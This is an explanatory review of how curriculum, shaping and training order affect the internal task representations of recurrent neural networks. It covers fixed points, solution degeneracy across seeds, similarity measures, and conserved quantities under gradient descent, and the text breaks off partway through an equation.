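# How curriculum, shaping and training order affect the task representations of recurrent networks

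## Recurrent networks, shaping and the ways in which training history can matter

A recurrent neural network is a set of simple computing units that feed back on one another, so its present state depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. Neuroscientists train these networks on the tasks they give laboratory animals, such as remembering a cue, judging a noisy stimulus or waiting for the right moment, and then study the trained network as a model of how a brain might do the same task. Animals usually reach these tasks through a long series of simpler ones, a procedure called shaping, whereas the networks usually begin on the full task with random connections. An animal and a network may reach the same score but solve the task in different ways, and the difference in training is one possible reason.

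### A network that remembers one pulse

The flip-flop task, named after an electronic memory circuit, is a convenient example. One input line is usually at zero but occasionally carries a brief pulse of +1 or −1. The output must hold the sign of the latest pulse until a pulse of the opposite sign arrives. Because the input between pulses is zero whichever pulse came last, the network has to store the sign in its own state. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, studied a version with three input lines. The task is still a standard test. For example, *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) uses it to check a method for simplifying trained networks.

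Ehrlich, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *PsychRNN*, which describes a software package for this kind of modelling, use a common form of the network. Without its noise term, and with other letters, it reads

τ dh/dt = −h + Wφ(h) + Us + b

y = Vφ(h) + c

Here h is a list of numbers, one per unit, and makes up the network's state. The function φ turns each unit's state into its output, often by squashing it between −1 and +1, as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) does. The matrix W holds the strengths of the connections among the units, U carries the input s into them, and V combines their outputs into the answer y, the readout; b and c are constants. In words, each unit drifts back towards zero at a pace that the time constant τ sets, while signals from the other units and from outside push it away. A computer follows this motion in small steps of length Δt:

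h(t + Δt) = h(t) + (Δt/τ) [−h(t) + Wφ(h(t)) + Us(t) + b]

Before training, the weights in W, U and V are random and the output is useless. Gradient descent improves them by small corrections. The experimenter feeds in a sequence of pulses, compares the output with the right answer at every time step and adds up the squared differences:

E = ½ Σ [y(t) − y_target(t)]²

For each weight w, the computer then calculates the slope ∂E/∂w, which is how much the error would change for a slight change in the weight, and adjusts the weight a little in the direction that reduces the error: w ← w − η ∂E/∂w, where the learning rate η is a small number. The slope is hard to find because the same weight acts at every step, and an error now may stem from its effect fifty steps ago. The usual method, backpropagation through time, treats the run as a chain of steps, traces the error back along it and sums the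 weight's contributions. Jarne (2020), in *Exploring Flip Flop memories and beyond*, trained networks of 400 units on the three-line task in this way, with more than 15,000 sample sequences. Such a network has 160,000 connections among its units and only three outputs to get right, so more than one setting of the weights would probably work.

Long memories are hard to learn this way. If the feedback is weak and a disturbance shrinks by 5 per cent at each step, about 60 per cent of it is left after ten steps and less than 1 per cent after a hundred. The error signal shrinks by the same factor on its way back, so a pulse from a hundred steps earlier has almost no influence on the correction. This is one reason to start training with short gaps between pulses and lengthen them later.

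### Fixed points, attractors and limit cycles

A single unit is enough to show what training has to achieve. Set τ to 1, drop the constants, and let the unit feed back on itself with strength w:

dh/dt = −h + w tanh(h) + s

A fixed point is a state where the right-hand side equals zero under constant input, so the state does not change. With w below 1 and no input, the only fixed point is h = 0, so the unit returns to zero after any pulse and no memory of the pulse remains. With w = 2 there are three fixed points, at zero and at about ±1.9. The outer two are attractors, meaning that nearby activity moves towards them. The one at zero is unstable, so even a tiny disturbance moves the state away from it, towards one of the attractors.

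This is a one-bit memory. If the unit is at −1.9 when a pulse of +1 arrives, the state starts to climb, because an input above about 0.53 removes the lower attractor. If the pulse lasts a little more than three time units, the state crosses zero and continues to +1.9 after the input stops. If the pulse is shorter, the state falls back and the memory does not change. The squashing function is essential because the flip-flop needs two stable states, which a linear network cannot have, as Ger and Barak (2026) point out in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*.

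According to *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (2018), storing k bits requires 2^k stable fixed points, or attractors, and a network of k units can have up to 3^k fixed points in total, the rest of them unstable. Sussillo and Barak looked for fixed points in a trained network of 1,000 units by searching for states at which the speed of the activity drops to zero. They found 26. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three remembered signs, and most of the others were saddles, which draw activity in from almost every direction and let it escape along one. As they gradually strengthened a pulse, the network's state came closer to a saddle on the boundary between two memories and then, past a certain strength, crossed over to the new memory.

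Sussillo and Barak used a training algorithm other than gradient descent. Jarne used gradient descent and obtained the same arrangement of eight memories at the corners of a cube, although the cube was oriented differently in each of four networks. The routes between the memories seem to vary more than the memories do. In *From Redundancy to Minimality*, all the kinds of network compared had the expected memory states on two- and three-bit tasks, but on average only 24 to 55 per cent of the expected saddles.

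A network can hold a memory while its activity keeps changing. One way is a limit cycle, an attractor in the form of a closed loop that activity travels repeatedly and returns to after a small disturbance. Jarne (2020), in *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks*, trained 50-unit networks on a one-bit flip-flop with separate "set" and "reset" inputs. After a reset, the state could settle at a fixed point, or the units could go on oscillating, each with its own phase and amplitude. When the units oscillate, the readout sums their oscillations so that they cancel, and the output is as flat as it is at a fixed point. *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly* also reports fixed points, limit cycles and mixtures of the two, in networks that had learned to match patterns across a delay.

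Differences of this sort are differences in task representation, the pattern of internal activity by which a network or brain area encodes what the task requires. Activity represents a quantity if an observer can decode the quantity from it. This is a weak test, because an observer may be able to decode something that plays no part in producing the output. In the flip-flop, the attractor in which the state lies represents the choice between the two outputs. If a second input determines whether the network must report the latest sign or its opposite, the activity must also represent that rule. It may do so by moving to another region of state space, from which the same pulse leads to the other output. If the output must instead switch off ten seconds after the pulse, the activity must represent time. A state at rest at a fixed point cannot do this because it is the same after two seconds as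 after eight, but a state that drifts slowly along a path can.

### Where shaping comes from and why networks went without it

Shaping is "the differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response", a definition repeated in *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*. The trainer rewards the behaviour closest to the target so far, then requires something slightly closer. According to Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping*, the behaviourist B. F. Skinner first did this by hand in 1943, when he and two students taught a pigeon to bowl with a small wooden ball in a Minneapolis flour mill. Peterson adds that Skinner had written in 1937 as though he had already shaped rats to press levers in this way, but admitted some forty years later that he had not. The word "shaping" reached print in 1951 in Skinner's *How to Teach Animals*, which explains how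 to teach a dog to hold its head high. The trainer sights a line on the wall, rewards the dog whenever its head rises above it, then chooses a higher line.

Trainers need shaping because a reward can strengthen only what an animal already does. Skinner wrote in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953, excerpted online by EPFL) that the final response may at first have a very low probability, or none at all. Tong, Murthy and Reddy (2025) model this problem in *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior*. If a trick takes N correct actions in a row, and an untrained animal picks at random among K actions at each step, it succeeds on average once in K^N attempts, or once in 1,024 with four actions and five steps. A trainer who rewards the first step alone, then the first two, and so on, keeps success frequent enough for the animal to learn.

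Even so, the steps can be too large. Tong and colleagues simulated a teacher that made the sequence one action longer whenever the student did well. This failed when the student's untrained chance of getting each new action right was below about 15 per cent, because the student failed so often after each increase that it unlearned the earlier steps.

Gradient descent with the right answers supplied mostly avoids this trap. The error has a slope even when the network fails, so training does not have to wait for a lucky success. The network also starts with its inputs and outputs in place, while a mouse, in an example from *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2024), has to discover what a reward port is. The paper cites a survey that found only marginal benefits from curricula (planned orders of training) on standard benchmarks with supplied answers. Curricula have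 larger effects in reinforcement learning, where an artificial agent, like an animal, gets only rewards.

So there was little practical reason to copy the animals' training. Skipping it becomes a problem when the network is used as a model of the animal. A rat that must decide how long to wait for water already has a good deal of experience of waiting, which the network lacks. Ehrlich and colleagues built curricula into their software partly for this reason, and wrote in 2021 that it was poorly understood whether different training routes lead to different strategies or neural representations.

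### Three claims about training history

"Training history matters" can mean that history changes how fast a network learns, how well it finally performs, or, when performance is equal, how it solves the task internally. Evidence for one of these effects is often not evidence for the others.

The effect of training history on learning speed is the easiest to show. Ehrlich and colleagues trained networks from ten sets of random starting weights on a task of judging noisy stimuli. They used each set twice, once with weak stimuli only and once with a curriculum that began with strong stimuli and weakened them in four stages. The networks reached 90 per cent accuracy on the weak stimuli significantly sooner with the curriculum. But training stopped at 90 per cent in both conditions, so the experiment could not have found a difference in final performance, and the comparison did not include the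 networks' internal activity.

The order of training can affect final performance even when the tasks are the same. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) reports on recurrent networks that learned four tasks one after another: responding to a stimulus, responding after a delay, responding by the opposite rule, and responding by the opposite rule after a delay. The networks performed worse when tasks with the same rule were trained consecutively than when the rules alternated. The paper's explanation is that two similar tasks in a row push the network into a narrow range of solutions, from which the opposite rule is hard to reach. The two orders had the same first task and the same last task, so the last task alone cannot explain the difference. The comparison does not show whether more training on all four tasks would close the gap.

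That doubt applies widely, because with a fixed amount of training, a network that learns slowly will also perform poorly when tested. To establish a lasting effect on performance, researchers have to train until both learning curves are flat. Lee and colleagues come nearer to this in simulations with noisy learning. For some levels of noise, networks that had first practised the component skills learned the combined task, while networks trained on it directly failed, though both had enough training to succeed without noise.

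By contrast, task scores cannot support or refute the claim that training history affects a network's internal solution. Two flip-flop networks could both perform without errors while one holds its memory at a fixed point and the other on a limit cycle. If only the second was previously trained on rhythms, that training may have led to the limit cycle. The difference may also be unrelated to training history, since Jarne found both kinds of memory without varying it.

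### Path dependence and what a clean test needs

Path dependence means that networks given an identical last stage of training still differ because of their earlier training. It is easy to confuse with variation between seeds. A seed is the random number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training data, and networks with different seeds can reach different solutions after the same course of training. If one group of networks is trained with a curriculum and another without, and every network has its own seed, some individual networks will differ whether or not the curriculum had an effect.

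Training one network on task A and then B, and another on B and then A, is not enough to settle whether training order matters. As Mutlu (2026) explains in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, the two networks differ in what they learned last, and networks readily lose an old skill while they acquire a new one (catastrophic forgetting). Mutlu therefore adds a common last stage and compares A→B→C with B→A→C. The networks in that study classify images and are not recurrent, but the same reasoning applies to recurrent networks. Ger and Barak use a similar design on recurrent networks. They take pairs of networks with identical starting weights and train one on the flip-flop and the other on adding up a stimulus over time, then train both to imitate the same third network.

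A clean test starts both networks from the same weights, so that the seed can't explain any difference between them. The last stage must use the same examples in the same order, the same learning rate and the same number of updates. Many versions of gradient descent also keep a running average of past gradients, which Mutlu clears before this stage so that only the weights can carry over the effects of earlier training.

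The total amount of training must also match. Reversing the order of two equally long stages keeps it the same. Matching is harder when comparing shaping with direct training, because the shaped network has had extra practice. If the directly trained network gets the same number of additional updates on the target task, it has had more practice on that task. The networks cannot match on both measures, so a careful study reports one comparison with equal total updates and another with equal updates on the target task.

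Finally, the networks' performance has to match, or an internal difference may show only that one network is further along in learning the task. Mutlu decided in advance that both networks had to reach at least 97 per cent accuracy and differ by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Networks with the same average accuracy can still make different mistakes, so it also helps to compare their answers case by case.

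Even a test that meets all these conditions has two limitations. First, training can amplify tiny differences, so twins might drift apart for reasons unrelated to what they learned first. A useful control is a pair with the same history but reshuffled examples; the effect of history is whatever exceeds the difference within that pair. Ger and Barak instead train a classifier on the weights of some of the networks and test whether it can predict which task the others learned first, which is possible only if history affects the weights consistently. Second, a difference that survives 10,000 updates of common training might not survive a million, so any finding of path dependence holds for a last stage of a certain length. The strict form of the test is impossible with animals because nobody can start two rats from the same synapses, so experimenters have to compare groups large enough for individual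 differences to average out.

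## How much identically trained networks differ

An effect of training history has to exceed the spread among networks that differ only in their seeds. This spread exists because many different solutions perform a task equally well, which is called solution degeneracy. Several research groups have measured it by training hundreds or thousands of networks on one task while varying only the seed, or the seed and the type of network. Some found several distinct strategies, while others found essentially one. Much of the disagreement comes from which tasks they chose and how they measured similarity.

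### Different solutions from different starting weights

In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) first trained 10,000 small networks from random weights. Each network had two tanh units, four weights and no input. Its state started at (1, 0) and had to be at (0, 1) ten time units later. In some trained networks, the state settles at a fixed point near the target. In others, it joins a limit cycle that passes near the target. In the rest, it passes through the target at the right moment and then decays to zero. The error is equally low in all three cases because it depends only on the state at time ten.

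Identically trained networks differ partly because of feedback itself. In a linear version with two time steps, the final state is W·W·h, so training has to find a matrix whose square gives the required final state. A matrix can have several square roots, just as 4 has the roots 2 and −2. W and −W produce the same final state, but their intermediate states have opposite signs. Such solutions lie on separate branches. In the nonlinear network, too, some solutions formed a continuous band while others lay in isolated regions, and the starting weights largely determined which solution a network reached. Training history could therefore affect the outcome, since pretraining changes the weights from which the last stage starts.

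Turner and colleagues then studied three tasks from animal experiments. In interval reproduction, the network receives a Ready pulse and, 20 to 50 time steps later, a Set pulse, then must wait the same interval before producing a Go pulse. In delayed discrimination, it must report which of two pulses was larger, and in interval discrimination, which of two intervals was longer. For each task, they trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 units with the same settings but different random initializations.

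One network used a single path for both halves of interval reproduction: the Ready pulse started the state along a path that ended in the Go output, and the Set pulse moved it back to an earlier point on that path. Another network timed the first interval on a nearly circular path, and the Set pulse sent its state to a different region of state space. Both networks were accurate on the trained intervals. When Turner and colleagues made the first interval longer than any in training, the first network reached the end of its path and produced a Go pulse before the Set pulse, while the second network's state kept going round a limit cycle. The second network also responded again if another Set pulse came after the Go, although its activity on ordinary trials did not indicate that it would.

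Delayed discrimination gave a similar result. One network held the size of the first pulse at a nearly fixed point, and another held it on a limit cycle. The second network answered correctly throughout the trained range, but its output began to oscillate with larger pulses and longer delays.

To count the solutions, Turner and colleagues reduced each network to a graph. Each node is a region of state space whose states share the same output and the same possible pasts and futures, and the arrows show where the state goes by itself or after an input. On interval reproduction, four graphs covered 93 per cent of the 400 networks. A classifier given a network's activity on trained intervals predicted its graph better than chance, but it confused the two most common types, which differ only in what happens after the Go pulse. An experimenter who recorded only ordinary trials would probably count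 these two types as one solution.

### Measures of similarity

Other comparisons use the activity itself. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares its geometry. The researcher gives both networks the same inputs and records their states at the same m moments. The states of the first network form the rows of a matrix X, with one column per unit, and those of the second form Y. After subtracting the mean from every column, the researcher calculates K = XXᵀ, an m × m table of how similar the first network's states are at each pair of moments, and L = YYᵀ, the same table for the second network. In its usual linear form,

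CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 if the two tables are proportional and 0 if the two sets of activity are uncorrelated. The networks can have different numbers of units, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either network's activity does not change the score. A related score, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), first discards the directions in which activity hardly varies, then finds the linear transformations that maximize the correlation between the two networks' remaining activity.

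Both scores treat the moments as separate samples. Shuffling the rows of X and Y in the same way leaves CKA unchanged, so it contains no information about which state leads to which. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) fills this gap. It combines each recorded state with several earlier ones, fits a matrix A that predicts the next combination from the present one, and measures how far apart the two networks' matrices remain after the best possible rotation C:

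d = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The size of d depends on settings such as the number of earlier states, so distances are comparable only under the same settings.

CKA also gives most weight to the largest fluctuations, whether or not they matter for the task. Suppose one network stores a single number along one direction of its activity, and a second contains an exact copy of that memory plus 99 unrelated signals of the same size. Their CKA is 1/√100, or 0.1, although both may use the same memory. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that irrelevant activity can push the score arbitrarily close to zero in this way. CKA can also be high when the dynamics differ. A memory that rests at a fixed point and one that circles the same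 point in a small loop (a limit cycle) give almost the same table, and so a CKA near 1.

### Similar fixed points with different geometry

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues compared the geometry and fixed points of trained networks. They used 30 seeds for each combination of four network types, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, which made 2,880 networks per task. The network types ranged from plain recurrent networks to ones with trainable gates that control how the state changes. The tasks were the three-bit flip-flop, producing a sine wave at a frequency set by the input, and context-dependent integration, where a cue determines which of two noisy inputs the network must add up while ignoring the other.

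On all three tasks, SVCCA separated the networks by type and by activation function, and CKA gave similar groupings. For the flip-flop, they also released each network's state 100 times from near each fixed point, recorded where it went, and built a graph from the frequencies. These graphs were very similar across network types, with eight attractors and the saddles between them.

This agreement has exceptions. The method can compare only networks with the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues left out those with an unusual number. These were fewer than 10 per cent of the networks, but they are the ones most likely to have solved the task differently. In context-dependent integration, the arrangement of fixed points still varied with the activation function. On the same task, SVCCA could give a higher similarity score to a trained and an untrained network than to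 two trained networks with different activation functions, so a high score is weak evidence that two networks work in the same way.

Turner and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of the 2019 survey to the choice of tasks and to their own use of unfamiliar inputs. When they tested networks on context-dependent integration, the responses to unfamiliar inputs differed in degree but not in kind, so the task seems to matter. They conjecture that the survey's tasks specify the output at every moment, whereas theirs require one informative answer at the end and leave the activity unconstrained until then.

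This cannot be the whole explanation, because the units in some of Jarne's one-bit flip-flop networks oscillated even though the networks had to hold their output throughout. Jarne and Laje (2019), in *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks*, had also found that small networks trained on timing, logic and memory tasks could perform the same task with different dynamics.

Within a single set of networks, some features can recur while others vary. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks to switch among four rhythms on command. In every network, a largely separate population of units produced the slowest rhythm. How the three faster rhythms shared units varied from seed to seed, and so did the mechanism for switching between a given pair. Whether an experiment on training history finds an effect could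 therefore depend on which feature it compares.

### What makes the spread larger or smaller

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: the flip-flop, delayed discrimination, sine waves, and path integration (tracking a position from direction and speed). They used 50 seeds per condition and stopped training shortly after the error fell below a fixed threshold, so the networks performed about equally well.

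They measured degeneracy at three levels. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials (or, in delayed discrimination, the length of the delay) and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors. For dynamics, they averaged the DSA distance over all pairs of networks. For weights, they measured the distance between two connection matrices after reordering the units of one to match the other as closely as possible, because the numbering of units is arbitrary.

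They also split each network's activity into two subsets and computed the DSA distance between them. Distances between seeds were on average about ten times this noise floor. Studies of training history also need to measure both the noise floor and the distance between seeds, because a difference between two histories can exceed the noise and still be no larger than the difference between two seeds.

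| Factor that increases | Spread in dynamics | Spread in weights | Spread in behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | falls | rises | falls |
| Feature learning | falls | rises | rises |
| Network size | falls | falls | falls |
| Penalty on high-rank or dense weights | falls | falls | falls |

Huang and colleagues made tasks more complex by adding input and output channels, lengthening the delay or requiring an extra output. Fewer kinds of dynamics can solve a harder task, so the networks' dynamics become more alike. Their weights, however, differ more, because training on a harder task moves them further from their random starting points.

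Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal activity instead of relying on its initial random activity. Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike on the trained task but their behaviour on longer trials more variable, possibly because they had overfitted to the trained length. The benefit of size appeared when the strength of feature learning was held constant. In an ordinary set-up, larger networks tend to reshape their activity less, which can make their dynamics more varied. Geometry, measured by SVCCA, did not consistently follow any of these trends.

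Huang and colleagues suggest that an extra sub-task during shaping might make animals' solutions more alike, as the extra output did in networks. Their evidence for this is indirect, because the networks had the extra output throughout training rather than only in an earlier stage.

### Why training often finds the same simple solution

On some tasks, networks trained from different seeds hardly differ in their fixed points. Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *KPFlow*, trained 500 networks to remember a point on a circle and reproduce it after a delay. They varied the scale of the starting weights so widely that, before training, activity died away to a single fixed point in some networks and was chaotic in others. Whatever the scale, training typically produced a ring of fixed points. This is dynamic collapse, an extreme result of simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find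 solutions made of a few low-dimensional parts, such as fixed points and limit cycles, and to reuse those parts.

Hazelden and colleagues trace the collapse to the way gradient descent changes activity. It cannot adjust one moment of one trial separately, because the weights act at every moment of every trial. In a plain network, an error signal at one moment t₀ changes the motion of the state at another moment t in proportion to

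k(t, t₀) = s(t)·s(t₀) + φ(h(t))·φ(h(t₀))

where s is the input and φ(h) the output of the units. The influence is thus strong where inputs and activity are similar. If they vary along only a few directions, the changes that training can make are equally limited. Even for the largest starting weights, the number of effective directions was only about seven.

Networks with larger starting weights still had higher-dimensional activity after training, so a measure of geometry could show a difference between networks with the same ring of fixed points. If such different starting weights lead to the same ring, an earlier task may also have little effect on it. But the experiment doesn't establish this, because pretraining leaves organised structure in the weights that random starting weights don't have.

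### Solutions that ordinary training misses

Training with different seeds may reveal only a small part of the possible solutions. Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 ordinary networks on each of three tasks, with ten seeds at each of four weight scales, and repeatedly obtained the standard solutions. They cite Pagan and colleagues (2025), who found that many networks trained on a context-dependent decision task occupied only one corner of the range of solutions compatible with neural recordings.

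To reach other solutions, they developed a method called Iterative Neural Similarity Deflation. They train a reference network normally and then train a second one to reduce

E′ = E + λS

E is the task error, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and S is the share of the reference network's activity that a linear formula can predict from the second network's activity. Each later network is penalized for similarity to any of its predecessors. S is calculated after removing the part of the activity that drives the output, which all successful networks must share. Because the prediction runs from the second network to the reference, the penalty would stay high if the second network contained a copy of the reference solution among other signals, whereas CKA could fall almost to zero.

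On the flip-flop, the second network had no attractor at any of the eight memories and relied on continuing oscillations. On the circle task, the remembered angle rotated through state space during the delay. The flip-flop output of these alternative networks had small imperfections, and the standard networks usually performed slightly better under the training conditions. But one alternative network clearly outperformed the standard ones on the circle task when noise was strong and the memory period was long.

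In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) found alternatives without this loss of accuracy. They start from a trained network and look for weight changes that hardly alter its output. For a small change δ, the average squared mismatch with the original output is proportional to δᵀHδ, where H is a matrix of second derivatives. Directions in which this is close to zero are called "flat". The method takes a small step in a flat direction, corrects any mismatch by gradient descent, and repeats.

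On the three-bit flip-flop, undirected walks of this kind took networks about as far from the original as independent seeds are from one another, by both CKA and DSA. But the eight fixed points disappeared, and the state instead drifted within eight separate regions, mainly in directions that do not affect the output. A network can therefore be no farther from the original than another seed is on two standard measures, and still store memories differently.

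When Huang and colleagues steered the walks to maximise the CKA or DSA distance, the networks moved far beyond the range seen across seeds, while accuracy stayed above 99.9 per cent. But a network from a CKA-steered walk recovered less well from disturbances, and one from a DSA-steered walk gradually lost its memories over long delays. Further training on the same task barely moves a network along flat directions, so effects of earlier training could persist there. Loss-invisible overlaps in low-rank networks are a stricter case, since changing them alters neither the loss nor the activity.

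*Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that the brain uses the standard solution. It studies a linear network that must reproduce the size of a pulse after a delay τ, with no constraint on the output at other times. Keeping the weights small favours a single persistent direction of activity that holds the value until the response, and gradient descent from small starting weights finds a similar solution. Keeping the activity small instead favours a chain in which the signal passes through many directions and grows only as the response approaches.

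The chain is sensitive to noise. Let x(t) be the activity that follows a pulse of size 1, and q(t) the sensitivity of the final output to a disturbance at time t. The state at any point in the delay must lead to an output of 1, so q(t)·x(t) = 1 throughout. Weaker activity therefore requires greater sensitivity. If Eₓ and E_q are the totals over time of the squared lengths of x and q, then

Eₓ · E_q ≥ τ²

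In nonlinear networks, the stable fixed points disappeared once the pressure to save activity passed a certain level.

Qian and Pehlevan also trained networks to reproduce one choice-related signal from recordings of mouse motor cortex. Networks trained with noise and moderate pressure to keep activity low best reproduced other features of the recordings. One of these features was that directions in which activity varies little can strongly influence the choice, and CKA gives such directions little weight. When an ordinary network fails to match an animal's brain, the cause could therefore be the pressure to keep activity low or the missing shaping, and the mismatch alone cannot show which.

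## Theory of which traces of earlier training survive

Earlier training can affect the final network only if the final task has more than one solution and the final stage of training does not erase the differences that earlier training produced. The surveys of identically trained networks show that many tasks have more than one solution. Whether the differences survive depends on how the learning rule moves the weights among solutions that perform equally well. This can be calculated exactly for simple networks, and in the simplest case ideal gradient descent leaves no trace of an intermediate task.

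### A network with two weights

As an illustration, take a network with one input x, one hidden unit and one output. The weight m carries the input into the unit and the weight z carries the unit's activity to the output, so the output is z·m·x. The task is to multiply the input by a number p. With x = 1, the error is

E = (zm − p)²

Any pair of weights whose product is p solves the task. For p = 1, the weights could be 1 and 1, or 2 and 0.5, or 10 and 0.1.

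Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If τ now stands for training time, gradient flow changes the weights as follows:

dz/dτ = −2(zm − p)m

dm/dτ = −2(zm − p)z

Multiplying the first line by 2z and the second by 2m gives the same right-hand side, −4(zm − p)zm. So z² and m² change at the same rate, and the imbalance z² − m² stays constant throughout training, whatever p is.

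Suppose the network starts at z = 2 and m = 0.5, which solves p = 1 and has an imbalance of 3.75. Training on p = 3 takes it to the only positive pair with a product of 3 and the same imbalance, about z = 2.33 and m = 1.29. Training on p = 1 again returns it to exactly z = 2 and m = 0.5, the same weights it would have if it had stayed on p = 1 throughout.

The starting weights, by contrast, have a permanent effect, because gradient flow preserves their imbalance whatever the task. A network that starts at 1 and 1 has an imbalance of zero, so it will never reach 2 and 0.5, however long it trains.

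*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) proved a general version of this result, similar to Noether's theorem in physics. Under a mild condition, every continuous change of the weights that leaves the error unchanged has a matching quantity that gradient flow keeps constant. Doubling z and halving m, for example, leaves the output unchanged, and therefore the error. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) gives a short proof for two-layer linear networks, where matrices replace z and m. These quantities also help predict where training ends, because each of their values corresponds to a different path to a solution (*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, 2025).

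### How ordinary training changes the imbalance

Ordinary training differs from gradient flow in several ways, including weight decay, which shrinks every weight by adding −λz to the first equation and −λm to the second. The imbalance then shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λτ). A network that starts at 2 and 0.5 and keeps training on p = 1 moves along the set of solutions towards z = m = 1, the solution with the smallest weights. Weight decay also pulls the product slightly below 1, to 0.995 if λ is 0.01. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves the same exponential rate for a much larger class of networks built from multiplied weights.

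The function is practically the same as before, but the network will learn its next task differently. Its output changes at the rate

d(zm)/dτ = −2(zm − p)(z² + m²)

At 2 and 0.5 the last factor is 4.25, and at 1 and 1 it is 2. Learning towards p = 3 therefore starts less than half as fast from 1 and 1 as from 2 and 0.5.

In this example, the imbalance that remains under weight decay is a trace of how long the network trained, but not of the earlier task, because the imbalance shrinks at the same rate for every p. If two networks with the same starting weights train for equally long, one on p = 3 and the other on p = 5, they end with the same imbalance, and a common last stage on p = 1 brings them to the same weights.

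Steps of finite size do leave a trace of the task. With learning rate η, each step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − 4η²(zm − p)², so the imbalance shrinks most while the error is large. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) also notes that the imbalance stays constant under gradient flow but not under gradient descent. With η = 0.01, the detour from p = 1 to p = 3 and back lowers the imbalance by only about 1.5 per cent.

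Most training also uses small random batches of examples, which makes each step noisy. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analysed this noise in the same two-weight network. The noise shrinks the imbalance exponentially, much as weight decay does, and does so faster when the learning rate is higher or the batches are smaller. The rate also depends on how much the gradient varies between examples, so two tasks can leave different imbalances behind. When Ziyin and colleagues instead added noise unrelated to the examples directly to the weights, the imbalance wandered ever further from its starting value. Random fluctuations in synapses might blur a trace in this way.

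Weight decay, finite steps and batch noise all push the imbalance towards zero. Over a short time, they may leave networks with different histories with different imbalances, but over a long enough time they remove that difference, along with the effect of the starting weights.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, estimated how long training must run to erase the influence of a network's starting weights. Over K steps with batches of b examples, the erasing effect of batch noise grows as η²K/b and that of weight decay as ληK. For Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size of each weight separately, the erasing effect grows as ηK. They derived these rates for linear networks and tested them on non-recurrent image classifiers by varying the scale of the random starting weights.

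With ordinary gradient descent at a low learning rate and batches of 128, every classifier fitted its training images almost perfectly, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0 per cent for the smallest starting weights to 58.6 per cent for the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data barely changed this gap. Adam reduced it to 4.3 percentage points in 300 passes, and a well-tuned standard recipe with a higher learning rate and weight decay removed it.

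The effect of weight decay strength was roughly consistent with the two-weight formula. When ληK was about 0.94, the formula predicts that 15 per cent of the imbalance would remain, and the remaining gap was 17.4 points. When ληK was about 4.7, it predicts that less than 0.01 per cent would remain, and the gap was below one point.

The number of updates in a shared final stage is therefore a poor guide to whether that stage could have erased the effects of earlier training. The learning rate, weight decay and type of optimizer matter at least as much. However, an earlier task changes the weights in more complicated ways than a single number like the starting scale can capture, and these changes may take longer to disappear.

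### Ten numbers that describe learning in a recurrent network

Ger and Barak carried this kind of analysis over to recurrent networks with the simplest low-rank connectivity, rank one. Four lists of N numbers, one number per unit, contain all the weights. The list m carries the input in and z reads the output. The other two define the feedback: the network weighs its activity by v and feeds the total back along u. With linear units, the equations are

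dh/dt = −h + u(v·h)/N + mx

y = z·h/N

If the activity h starts at zero, it is always a mixture of m and u, h = κ_m m + κ_u u. Substituting this into the equations leaves two changing quantities, however many units there are:

dκ_m/dt = −κ_m + x

dκ_u/dt = −κ_u + σ_vm κ_m + σ_vu κ_u

y = σ_zm κ_m + σ_zu κ_u

Each σ is an overlap, the average product of corresponding entries in two lists. For example, σ_zm = z·m/N. These four overlaps determine the network's output for every input, and so its error, even though a network of 500 units has 2,000 weights. Ger and Barak therefore call them loss-visible.

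Their test task was to produce a fading memory of the input, in which the response to a brief pulse decays as e^(−ct). Without feedback, activity fades at a rate of 1, and feedback slows this to 1 − σ_vu. For c = 0.2, the network needs σ_vu = 0.8, σ_zm = 1 and σ_zu·σ_vm = 0.8. The task has many solutions because only the product of the overlaps σ_zu and σ_vm matters, and because countless sets of weights have the same overlaps.

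Gradient flow acts on the weights, and the overlaps move as a result. Let g_zm be the slope of the error with respect to σ_zm, and so on, and let ‖m‖² be the average square of the numbers in m. Then

N dσ_zm/dτ = −(‖m‖² + ‖z‖²) g_zm − σ_mu g_zu − σ_zv g_vm

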